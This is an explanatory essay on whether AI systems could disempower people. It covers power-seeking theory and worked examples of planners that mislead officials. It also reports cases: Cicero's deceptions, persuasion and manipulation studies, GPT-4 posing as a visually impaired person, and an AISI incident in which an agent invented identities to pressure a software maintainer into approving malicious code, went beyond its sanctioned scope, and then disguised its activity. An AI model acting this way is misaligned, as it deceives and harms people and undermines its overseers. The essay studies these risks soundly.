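# AI and human disempowerment: could people become chess pieces in the strategies of machines?

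## What does it mean to call people chess pieces?

Human disempowerment is the loss of people's ability to influence outcomes or command resources. In the study of artificial intelligence (AI), the term refers to the worry that people might live among capable systems, perhaps in comfort, but have little say over what happens. This could come about in two different ways. A system with a goal might persuade, pay, deceive or threaten people, treating them like anything else that affects the goal. Or governments and companies might find that they can do without people's work and cooperation and gradually stop taking account of them, without any machine having set out to rule anyone.

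A chess piece is necessary to the game but has no control over how it is played. If people became chess pieces, they might stay busy, and even useful, but they would be serving plans that are not their own. The comparison is much older than AI, and Adam Smith used it to argue that people are very poorly suited to being used as chess pieces.

### Smith's man of system

The Scottish philosopher Adam Smith described a reformer in love with his own plan of government in *The Man of System*, a passage from Part VI of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*. The reformer will not accept the smallest departure from his plan, whatever interests or prejudices stand in the way. He supposes that he can arrange the members of a society as easily as a hand arranges chessmen. He overlooks that chessmen move only when the hand moves them, whereas in society "every single piece has a principle of motion of its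 own". Smith expected the game to go on "easily and harmoniously" if the legislator pushed people in the direction they were already moving, but expected misery and disorder if the two directions conflicted.

The book first appeared in 1759, but Smith added Part VI only in its last edition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adam Smith's Moral and Political Philosophy*. The same entry describes, throughout his work, a respect for ordinary people's judgement and a suspicion of large-scale plans for reform, which he thought ignored local knowledge. But shortly after the chessboard passage, he granted that a statesman may need some general idea of what good law looks like. He thought it was arrogant to insist on establishing all of it at once and against all opposition.

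Smith's reformer fails because he never considers how the pieces move. His failure offers little reassurance about a planner who has studied their movement. Someone who could predict what people want, fear and believe would not need to push against them. He could arrange matters so that they moved where he wanted of their own accord. Smith's chessboard passage does not discuss such a planner, but a French friar did in 1948, about two months after the book that launched the science of cybernetics came out.

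### Dubarle, Wiener and the governing machine

On 28 December 1948, Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican with a strong interest in logic, reviewed Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* in the Paris newspaper *Le Monde*. In the book, Wiener, an American mathematician, set out a general science of control and communication in animals and machines. Triclot (2010) points out in *La machine à gouverner*, a study of the article and its reception, that almost no computers in the modern sense existed anywhere at the time, and certainly none in France. Dubarle reasoned from a handful of devices, several of them only projects, such as predictors for aiming anti-aircraft guns, a machine to run a postal cheque office and a machine to play chess.

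Dubarle's argument starts from the statistical regularity of mass behaviour. A machine could collect data on production and markets, combine them with the average psychology of human beings, and work out the likeliest course of events. It would need only probabilities, as an anti-aircraft predictor does. He saw no obstacle in principle to the machine also picking the best decision, at least within limits, because a chess-playing machine would do the same. Dubarle then turned to the theory of games, in which the mathematician John von Neumann had analysed contests between players who each look for the best policy against the others. If public life is such a game, a state with the machine becomes the shrewdest player in every part of it, and the only one that coordinates all the rest. Just by playing well, without violence, it could leave everybody else a choice between almost immediate ruin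 and cooperation with the plan.

So the planner in Dubarle's article takes account of the principle of motion in each piece, and forecasting it is his main tool. Dubarle doubted that the forecasts would hold, because human games have loose rules that change during play, partly as the players react to each result. He cited the Gallup poll's failure in the presidential election that Harry Truman had just won. As far as he could see, only two conditions could make the game stable. Either the mass of players does not understand what is happening, and skilled players exploit or even organise this, or the mass willingly leaves its decisions to a few privileged players for the sake of stability. Both conditions stabilise the game by removing Smith's "principle of motion" from the pieces. Dubarle feared a world state that would be worse than hell for anyone who saw it clearly.

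The usual English version of the article is the one Wiener (1950) quoted at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, and it differs from the French in small ways that affect the meaning. In the original, reprinted in full in *Règne machinal* (2021) by the French activist group Pièces et main d'œuvre, the machine might manage economic phenomena as well as public opinion, while the English at that point mentions only opinion. Dubarle also wrote of lovers of *le meilleur des mondes* dreaming of the machine. The English has "the best of worlds", but the phrase is also the French title of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, so a French reader would have caught the sneer. By September 1950, as Triclot recounts, Dubarle saw less urgency and was telling readers of the review *Esprit* that the means for scientifically effective government had hardly begun to exist and that there was time to think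 about it.

Wiener took the warning seriously but saw the danger in people, because he thought the governing machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. He feared that "a human being or a block of human beings" would use such machines to control everyone else. He also feared that political leaders would do the same without machines, through techniques as narrow and indifferent to human possibility as if a mechanism had produced them. He thought something like this was already happening on both sides of the Cold War, where groups of policy-makers planned by the theory of games. He extended the point to offices, laboratories, armies and corporations, because he considered an organisation that uses people as cogs and levers to be a machine in every sense that mattered to him.

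His reassurance about the machine itself was provisional. He wrote that the machine's weakness saves us "so far", because it "cannot yet" take in the vast range of possibilities in human affairs. He didn't treat obedience as guaranteed either, and warned in the same chapter that a machine that can learn need not make the decisions that people would have made or would accept. How much of the old weakness remains is an empirical question, but the fear about the block of human beings does not depend on the answer, because even a crude and fully obedient machine can help a few people control the rest.

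### Three claims in one picture

Calling people chess pieces may mean that a player steers them. Suppose a navigation app sends every tenth driver along a slower road to keep the motorway flowing. The app is the player. The driver turns the wheel himself, believes he is on his best route, and serves a purpose nobody mentioned to him. Whether the app uses him merely as a means depends on what its calculation includes. If his lost minutes count against the slower route, his aims have at least some weight. If only traffic flow counts, this is instrumental use of people, which means influencing them only as steps towards a goal and giving no weight to their own aims.

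A different claim is that people are left out of the game. For example, a town council might close a branch library without a hearing because a model of visitor numbers recommends it. Nobody manipulated the library's users, but the decision took account only of their visits, not their opinions. The player here is an institution, but people can drop out of decisions without any player wanting them out. The thesis of gradual disempowerment, which Jan Kulveit and co-authors put forward in 2025, is that humanity will lose influence in this way.

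People can also be chess pieces when they choose only among moves that someone else has picked. Suppose a personnel officer sets up a program to cut two hundred applications to three, and the head of department hires whichever of the three she likes best. She chooses freely, but the program has already removed 197 candidates. The player here is a human with a machine, and his power over her is agenda control, meaning power over which options the deciders see and in what order. Dubarle's choice between ruin and cooperation is restricted in the same way, though the options are much worse.

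Any of these players could have done any of these things. A company can steer its customers, and a program that nobody watches closely can shorten a list. The claims are worth separating because each needs its own evidence and its own remedy. A ban on manipulation would not have helped the library's readers. In the hiring case, a human already made the final decision, so a rule requiring that would not have changed the options. A public hearing would have given the readers a voice, but someone could still have manipulated what they said there. Each case also raises the question of whether people could take back control. The driver can switch the app off tomorrow if he finds out what it does. The readers can vote against the council, but the library may have been turned into flats before the election.

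The chess comparison also misleads in places. Chess has fixed rules, two sides with exactly opposed interests, and players who control the pieces from outside the game. Societies often have none of these features. Unlike people, chess pieces also have no wants, so they lose nothing when a player moves them.

### Agency, disempowerment and the other terms

Smith's "principle of motion" is close to what later writers call agency, a person's or group's capacity to set aims and to shape what happens by acting on them. Agency requires both parts. A prisoner may know exactly what he wants and be unable to do anything about it. A shopper has the means to act, but if an advertiser planted her wants, it is doubtful that she set those aims herself.

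A person, a group or humanity as a whole can be disempowered, and this can happen at one level without happening at the others. An old man who can no longer manage his own affairs has lost influence even if his country governs itself as well as ever. Conversely, every resident of a town may enjoy a wider choice of goods, films and advice each year while the residents together lose control over how the town develops. This collective disempowerment is easy to miss because no one's daily life gets worse.

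Disempowerment is relative when people stay well off but lose their share of influence, like a shareholder whose dividends grow while new share issues shrink his vote to almost nothing. It is absolute when people can no longer secure even basic needs. It is permanent when they have no realistic means of recovery, however well off they are. A prosperous population that could never again replace its rulers would be permanently disempowered.

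A strategic context is a situation in which the best action depends on what others will do, as in war, diplomacy, negotiation and business competition. Rivals change their prices in response to a company's plans, whereas the weather does not respond to a farmer's. A planner in a strategic context therefore has reason to predict other people's beliefs and expectations and, if possible, to change them.

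A language model is a program that engineers train on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, and then usually train further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. An AI agent is a system, now often built around a language model, that carries out a task over many steps. It takes actions, such as running code, sending messages or spending money, and adjusts to the results. The difference matters for the chess comparison because a language model that only answers questions can affect the world through the person who reads the answer, while an agent can contact people who never asked it anything.

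An AI system is aligned when its behavior matches what the people it should serve intend or value. This definition doesn't specify who those people are. The few owners Wiener had in mind could have a machine perfectly aligned with them and still use everyone else as chess pieces, so alignment in this narrow sense would not be enough to prevent disempowerment.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when there is evidence that it is wrong. Wiener already complained that modern people would accept machine-made decisions "without too much inquiry" into the principles behind them. Because of this bias, people can keep formal authority over decisions that a machine effectively makes. An official who signs whatever the machine recommends still appears to be in charge on the organisation chart.

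### Why delegation is not the same thing

Handing over a task is not always a loss. A passenger leaves the flying to the pilot and a client leaves the tax return to the accountant, and both get more of what they wanted than they would have managed alone. In Smith's terms, the piece's own motion coincides with the motion the hand gives it, and in these cases the person also chose to delegate.

Such an arrangement stays harmless because the person who delegates has set the aim, can find out roughly how things are going, and can withdraw without intolerable loss. He need not be able to withdraw at every moment. An airline passenger cannot and should not take the controls mid-flight. It is enough that he can choose another airline next time and that inspectors can ground the aircraft.

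The willing deference that Dubarle described fails this test. A public that leaves every decision to a few privileged players has also delegated, but if the stability of the game depends on its continuing to defer, it cannot take those decisions back without upsetting the game. Delegation can also go wrong more slowly. Smith held, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that people develop better moral judgement by making moral judgements. If other kinds of judgement also need practice, a person who hands over all of them may keep the right to take a task back long after losing the competence to do it.

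## Why would a planning system use people as means?

A machine can use people merely as means without any ill will. It only has to choose its actions by their results and have a goal that does not refer to the people involved. The standard model of rational choice shows how this happens, because it treats a person's reaction the same way it treats the weather, as a condition that affects the result of an action.

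### How a planner counts a person

A planner, for this purpose, is a system that compares possible actions by what they would probably lead to and takes the one that comes out best. It estimates how likely each outcome is under each action. It also gives each outcome a number, called its utility, for how well that outcome meets the goal. It then multiplies each utility by its probability, adds up the products, and picks the action with the largest total:

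EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here EU(a) is the expected utility of action a, and o stands for an outcome. P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the planner takes the action, U(o) is the outcome's utility, and Σₒ means "add up over all outcomes". When the outcome depends on what somebody else does, the probability splits into two parts:

P(o | a) = Σᵣ P(r | a) × P(o | a, r)

The new letter r stands for a response the person might give. P(r | a) is how likely the action is to produce that response, and P(o | a, r) is how likely the outcome is given both the action and the response. The person appears nowhere else in the formula unless U also depends on him. A planner that sends lorries across a border would treat the chance that a customs officer waves them through exactly as it treats the chance of ice on the road, as a fact about the environment that varies with the route.

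Suppose a planner needs an official's signature on a permit. He signs with probability 0.6 if it argues its case openly and 0.8 if it tells him a misleading story. The planner assigns a value of 1 to the signature and 0 to everything else, so it misleads him because the story has the higher expected value. If open argument had worked with probability 0.9, the same planner would have been honest, but it would have had no more regard for the official.

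Suppose the designers subtract a penalty, w, whenever the planner misleads someone. The story then scores 0.8 − w, so the planner gives it up once w exceeds 0.2. If w is 0.1, the planner gives some weight to the official's interest in the truth but still misleads him. A penalty that is large enough today may be too small later. If the planner improves and its story would succeed with probability 0.95, w must exceed 0.35. A penalty above 0.4 would always be enough here, because no story can do better than succeed every time. But if the signature were worth 10 instead of 1, the designers would need a penalty above 4.

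Leaving something out of a goal amounts to giving it a weight of zero, so the planner will sacrifice any amount of it for the smallest gain in something the goal includes. Adding a penalty fixes only an omission that somebody thought of. A planner penalized for every false statement can still choose true statements that leave the official with a false belief, or give him the form at the end of a long day.

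Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, came to the same problem through machines that play draughts and chess. The newer machines periodically reviewed past games and adjusted the weight they gave to factors such as captured pieces and mobility to fit the games that had been won. A draughts machine of this kind could beat its programmer with tactics he had not foreseen. Wiener then considered a machine that learns to fight a war. It would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might choose a strategy that won on points but destroyed the country.

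His more everyday example is a bottle factory that a machine runs for maximum output until the unsold bottles bankrupt the owner. He concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine in time, they should make sure beforehand that they have given it the goal they actually want, not merely one that resembles it. The goal of getting a signature invites this mistake, because whoever set it presumably wanted a permit that would survive an inquiry, but a signature is easier to specify.

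### Why more options help with most goals

The planner in the example uses one man to get one signature. A broader worry is power-seeking, which means acquiring resources, options or influence because they help with almost any goal. A machine that fetches coffee and a machine that proves theorems have different goals, but neither can achieve its goal if someone switches it off, and more money would probably help both. Researchers call this overlap instrumental convergence.

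Arithmetic shows why options are useful whatever the goal. Suppose nobody knows what a planner values, so we treat the worth of each option as a random number between 0 and 1. A planner with one option can expect 1/2. A planner that can take the better of two can expect 2/3, and one that can take the best of n can expect n/(n + 1). Each extra option helps, though by less than the one before.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this intuition into theorems. They used a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy lays down what the agent does in every state, and an optimal policy collects the largest discounted total. They defined the power that a state s gives the agent as

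POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the total reward an optimal policy collects starting from s. R(s) is the reward for being in s, which is subtracted because the agent doesn't control where it starts. E takes the average over all the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction at the front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. When the rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that can only stay switched off has a power of 1/2, and one that can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3.

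The theorems compare the options an agent has in two states. Suppose the first state offers every option the second does, once some states swap labels, and possibly more. Then the first state gives the agent at least as much power as the second under most reward functions. If the layout of the environment meets some further conditions, moving towards the larger set of options is also optimal for most reward functions.

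"Most" here means that, for any reward function, at least as many of the ways to assign its rewards among the states favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. This is because whenever an assignment favours the smaller set, swapping the rewards produces one that favours the larger. If an agent can end up in a workshop, in a garden or switched off, there are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to those outcomes. Being switched off gets the 3 in two of them, and in the other four an agent that cares about the long run does better to stay on. With a thousand possible outcomes, being switched off would come first in only one assignment out of a thousand.

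Turner and colleagues concluded that agents maximising their average reward over the long run tend to avoid being shut down in many such environments. In their toy environment, they proved that avoiding shutdown is best for at least half of the ways of assigning a set of rewards to outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) raised that minimum to three-quarters in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They also suggested that perhaps one reward function in a million would make it best for the player in the video game *Pac-Man* to die at once.

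These results are narrower than the papers' titles suggest. They concern optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments, unlike most real tasks. They also give equal weight to every way of assigning the rewards to states, although designers try to choose good rewards. Turner and colleagues acknowledged both limits. They only conjectured that optimal policies would accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, and said that they had no formal account of when one agent's power disempowers others. Their basic model contains a single agent, so it cannot represent one agent disempowering another.

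### From power to disempowerment

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith argued for the missing steps in words. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power today, such as research, strategy and persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans to pursue objectives, and they understand the world well enough to work out how gaining power over people would affect those objectives. He assigned a probability to each of six premises, assuming the earlier ones were true.

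| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
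| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

These probabilities multiply to about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He described the numbers as unstable, since doubling the third one, for example, doubles the result. The table is more useful for locating a disagreement than for estimating the risk. Someone who thinks engineers can easily train power-seeking out of their systems disagrees with the third premise, and can accept the first two without alarm.

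In Carlsmith's argument, people are one of several routes to power. A system that controlled automated factories and laboratories would need few people. Where it still needed human labour, it could use payment, promises, persuasion or threats to get it. Carlsmith did not assume that any of this would work, since a system that seeks power may well fail to get it, particularly against people who have help from their own AI systems.

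Having power over people also doesn't always disempower them. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) defines power over someone, roughly, as the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not. A basketball coach has this power over her players but does not disempower them, because they consented and they benefit. A system disempowers people if its power over them is illegitimate. Bales distinguishes this from two other losses, in which people might no longer be able to build good lives or humanity might no longer influence how civilisation develops. He finds that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting such AI is speculative. A system could mislead a thousand officials without coming close to the disempowerment described in Carlsmith's fifth premise.

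### Does useful mean likely?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, has called the idea of an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous", as Bales reports. Carlsmith discusses an objection that LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador raised in 2019: humans may seek power because evolution often favoured those who did, but AI systems will not share that history, so intelligence alone would not give them a drive to dominate.

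The objection is right that the planner formula contains no such drive. But the planner that misled the official had no such drive either, and it misled him because doing so worked. Carlsmith similarly replied that his argument rests on power being useful, not on AI being like humans. He gave more credit to another version of the objection, that engineers can train against ambition in AI, whereas evolution never tried to breed it out of us.

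Whether people pursue a goal also depends heavily on how much effort it takes. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, Carlsmith observed, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. If he is right, a system's modest behaviour when it has few opportunities is weak evidence about what it would do with many.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to a different step in the inference. The fact that power would help with many goals does not show that many agents will pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. In the terms of the worked example, he has a large w. A theorem about the usefulness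 of power does not determine how large a trained system's w will be.

Thorstad also has a neat reply to the argument that counts reward functions. Thorstad replaces the single switched-off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Perhaps they do, in which case the danger is easy to remove. Or perhaps a sensible agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much the same and ignore their number, in which case the number of states was a poor guide to the agent's behaviour to begin with.

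Thorstad makes a related point about shuffling an agent's values. A man who values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would rob her if the two numbers were swapped, but it does not follow that he is honest by luck. These objections seriously weaken the idea that one can predict a trained system by counting the goals it might have had. They do not show that training will give it the right goals, and he claims only that the leading arguments for catastrophe fall short.

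Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* keeps part of the idea. It finds that a rational agent would lean towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its desires, even if those desires were chosen at random. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds some tendency to keep options open, but argues that disempowering humans might close options because it could leave fewer agents to interact with. Ward, Semler and a co-author dispute the tendency to preserve desires, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality about means does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

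Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends the claim that power is a convergent goal but questions how much this helps predict what agents will do. He imagines an agent moving through a tree of choices and chance events towards a final outcome. The agent maximises expected utility but may have any preferences among outcomes. In many such trees, nobody can rank the agent's options by power without knowing what it wants. For instance, whether a newspaper or a fleet of ships confers more power depends on whether the owner wants to win an election or move grain. The ranking becomes much clearer when one option offers absolute or nearly absolute power, because an agent that can bring about any outcome can bring about the one it prefers. The argument is therefore most useful for predicting what an agent would do if offered such power, a situation no system has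 yet been in, and least useful for predicting the everyday choices of present systems.

### Are language models planners of this kind?

Whatever objectives a language model has emerge from its training, not from a utility function that someone wrote down. That training usually includes rewards for answers that people rate highly. Tarsney does not consider current language models "particularly agentic on their own". They become part of an agent when a program gives them an objective in ordinary language, carries out the plan they write, and reports the results to them.

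Carlsmith made a similar distinction in 2021, when GPT-3 was the best-known language model. He counted a model as a planner if it produced its output in order to bring about some result. A model could write an excellent business plan on request without doing this, and the text alone might not reveal whether it was. A planner didn't have to literally compute expected utilities, but its behaviour had to be close enough to planning for the same predictions to hold.

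Thorstad thinks language models weaken the case for alarm. The usual examples of machines with the wrong goal involve much simpler systems. One agent was rewarded when few dry tomatoes were visible, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. But a language model understands fairly well what people mean by an instruction. Thorstad tested this on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he called far from the best, using a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In it, a machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives every living person tumours so that it has enough trial subjects. GPT-4o rejected the plan on the grounds that its aim would be to save lives and end suffering.

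The refusal matters because Russell's machine is an extreme case of using people as means. If the model that writes an agent's plans also applies ordinary moral objections to them, the designers get some of their penalty w without having to specify it. But one answer to a hypothetical question shows only that the model can state the objection, not how much the objection would influence an agent under pressure to finish a task with hundreds of steps.

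Training on human ratings gives a more specific reason for doubt, because the rater is in much the same position as the official with the permit. When raters can no longer judge the work, work that only looks good earns the same rating as good work. Carlsmith pointed out that a system might then come to hide information from its raters or manipulate their preferences. He cited a system trained on human feedback to grasp an object, which instead learned to move its hand so that it only appeared to the human to be holding the object. The system could learn this without any concept of deception because the training rewarded an effect on the person watching, and a better understanding of morality would not remove that reward.

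Researchers disagree about how far training can correct the problem. Carlsmith thought it plausible that penalising every visible attempt to gain power would help a great deal. Tarsney finds it unclear whether reliably removing such tendencies will be hard, and cites Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argue that agents built on language models are easier to align than agents trained purely on rewards. On either view, the planner formula probably fits a language model best when the model works as an agent on a long task and its developers reward only the result. It fits less well when the model answers a single question.

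### People who notice

Smith's reformer forgot that his pieces move by themselves. The planner takes this into account, because P(r | a) estimates how people will respond. But people also react to being steered, which makes them harder to forecast than ice on a road. The 0.8 estimate for the misleading story holds only if the officials aren't expecting to be misled.

Suppose the planner needs two signatures from the same man, some weeks apart, and faces no penalty for misleading him. He signs with probability 0.6 if told the truth and 0.8 if misled. If he discovers a first deception before the second request, however, he signs the second time with a probability of only 0.1, whatever the planner tells him. Let d be the probability that he discovers it. Misleading him both times gets the planner 1.6 − 0.7d signatures on average, and being honest both times gets it 1.2. Being honest the first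 time and misleading him the second gets it 1.4, which is the best of the three once d exceeds about 0.29. His ability to react therefore protects him only at the first request, when the planner still needs his trust.

The planner needs a good estimate of d for this calculation, and such estimates take a lot of work. Wiener noted that great commanders had fought real opponents with known habits rather than perfect ones. Nelson relied on the inexperience of the continental navies, and Napoleon on the rigidity of an Austrian general. An astute chess theorist goes further and works out when opponents are about to abandon a fashionable line of play. Wiener wrote that each further level of prediction requires studying a much longer stretch of the past, and that trying to find the best policy at every level at once leads to "nothing but confusion".

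A planner can avoid some of this effort by making people easier to predict. It could deal with officials who never compare notes, or offer them only options that suit its purpose. If Gallow is right that rational agents lean towards leaving less to chance, they would prefer not to depend on people who might change their minds. Speed also helps the planner. Wiener warned that people may understand what a fast machine has done only long after it has finished, when criticism no longer has any effect. An official might, for example, discover both stories only after signing the second form, too late to hinder the planner.

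## Have AI systems already used people to reach their goals?

AI systems have already steered people towards goals that those people did not share, mostly because somebody told the systems to. A study may find that a system is able to influence people, that it will follow an instruction to influence them, or that it starts influencing them unprompted while working on some other task. These findings are easy to confuse, but only the third resembles the case of the planner that misled an official to get his signature.

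### Cicero and its allies

In 2022 Meta built Cicero, a program that plays the board game *Diplomacy*. Seven players compete for territory on a map. They negotiate privately in pairs, then all move at once, and players can break their promises. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that Cicero played anonymously against people in 40 online games. It sent 5,277 messages, scored more than twice the human average, and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

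Cicero combined a language model with a planning program. The planner predicted every player's moves from the board and the conversations so far, and chose Cicero's own move in response. It also chose a move for the ally Cicero was about to write to. From the moves the ally was likely to make, either because they would benefit him or because the conversation suggested them, it picked the one with the highest expected value for Cicero. The language model then wrote a message to match. This is close to the calculation in the permit example. At this step, the planner used the ally's interests only to predict what he might agree to.

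The developers tried to keep Cicero honest by basing each message on the move it intended to make that turn. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) uses game transcripts to dispute Meta's description of Cicero as "largely honest and helpful". In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there, and once England believed this, it told Germany that they were ready to attack. On another occasion, Cicero went offline for ten minutes and later said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

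Cicero's design may explain how it could break promises despite these efforts. It revised its planned moves after every message, so a promise could match the plan when sent but be out of date minutes later. For later turns, it only imitated what human players tend to do, so its promises about those turns had little to do with any plan. But Park and colleagues point out that a change of plan cannot explain the English case, because the plot with Germany came first. That case fits their definition of deception, which is systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, whether or not the system has beliefs of its own. The girlfriend excuse is harder to read as strategy, since a model trained on nearly 13 million messages between human players could produce it simply because people make such excuses.

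Cicero's success may also have come more from its tactics than from its diplomacy. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) covers 24 later games in which two to four people played and copies of Cicero took the remaining seats. The copies won 20 games. They held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if every seat had an equal chance. The human players could reliably, though not perfectly, tell which players were Cicero, and the experimenters doubted that it communicated as well as a human.

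Meta built Cicero to win a game of alliances, so influencing people was part of its task. Only its deceptions went beyond that task, and they contradicted what its developers said they wanted. The other players had also chosen a game in which the rules allow betrayal and it is common. Cicero shows that an AI planner can use people to reach its goal when its designers give it a contest to win, but not that it would do so where people expect good faith.

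### Persuasion to order

Outside games, researchers can instruct both an AI system and humans to change people's minds, then compare the results. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were chatting with a person or a language model. The researchers measured each change in opinion against a control group that had chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

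| Human persuaders | Average shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the topics themselves, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

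The AI replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Restricting the AI to roughly human speed and length cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, and the AI then did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were hardly any more likely to suspect lying when more of the claims were false. So the AI did not need to understand each person's "principle of motion" in any depth to gain its advantage, because it could supply more material than a human could type.

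When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months after the policy chats, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. They found no lasting effect on donations. A temporary shift can still decide a vote held the next day, but a lasting one would probably take repeated conversations, which the experiments did not test. The participants were also paid volunteers chatting with strangers, and the largest sum at stake was £1.

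These experiments are strong evidence that AI can influence people when someone tells it to, at least in text. They cannot show that a model would try to persuade anyone without being told to, because every model was instructed to persuade. They therefore bear more on Wiener's fear of "a block of human beings" using a machine than on the fear of a machine acting alone. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that influence could pass to whoever can afford the best systems, or to the companies that supply them, which can decide what positions their models will argue for. They also suggest that cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots campaigns compete with richer rivals.

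### A goal without a method

A model told to persuade people may still choose its own methods, and some methods respect people more than others. Google DeepMind studied this choice in Google's own model, Gemini 3 Pro (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*). The researchers recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India to consider a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About a third of them read cards that favoured one side. Another third talked to a model with a hidden goal, such as turning them against the policy, and instructions to use manipulative tactics. The rest talked to a model with the same kind of goal that was not told to manipulate them and was told not to deceive them or invent misinformation.

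The researchers looked for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. They used a language model to count these in the policy conversations. It detected at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the model given only the goal. Nobody had asked the latter to use these tactics, so this is some evidence that it chose how to influence people, although the prompt had already told it to win them over.

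More manipulation did not reliably bring more success. On public policy, both versions of the model changed people's views more often than the cards did, and the two versions did not differ significantly. On investments, the manipulative version was better at strengthening opinions that already favored its position, but no better at reversing opposing ones or getting people to stake their bonus. On health, the version with only a goal was worse than the cards at strengthening opinions, while the manipulative version reversed more opinions than either the cards or the other version. Beliefs tended to change less when the model appealed to guilt or fear and more when it disparaged other people, though Akbulut and colleagues treated these correlations as exploratory.

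The comparison with the cards does not isolate the effect of manipulation, because a conversation may hold people's attention better than a card. The funds and supplements were also invented, so nobody lost savings or took a harmful product. But because the tactics were only weakly linked to the results, a developer could train a model to avoid all eight without knowing whether it would then influence fewer people.

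### False identities in a security test

The clearest case of influence that nobody ordered comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its staff set agents a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks, in 122 runs with seven models. The staff gave the agents internet access to download tools, and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full ability. In ten of the runs, in late July 2026, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

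In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used software project to solve its challenge. It needed approval from a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes the project accepts. The agent researched the maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one of the maintainers to approve the code. After someone publicly questioned the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI found no evidence that any of the runs caused real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

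This closely resembles the permit example, with a maintainer in place of the official. The staff had not told the agent to deceive anyone, but they had not told it to avoid deception either, because it was not clear to them that models with alignment training needed that instruction. They were in effect relying on training to supply the penalty w, which was too small in these runs.

AISI said it had never before seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. In an earlier, milder case described in the survey by Park and colleagues, GPT-4 claimed to be a person with poor eyesight so that someone would solve an "I'm not a robot" puzzle for it.

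The conditions were unusual, however. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it had to go beyond its intended scope to solve the challenge, although agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. We also can't infer a rate for ordinary use from ten runs out of 122. A single agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind, so the runs were not independent.

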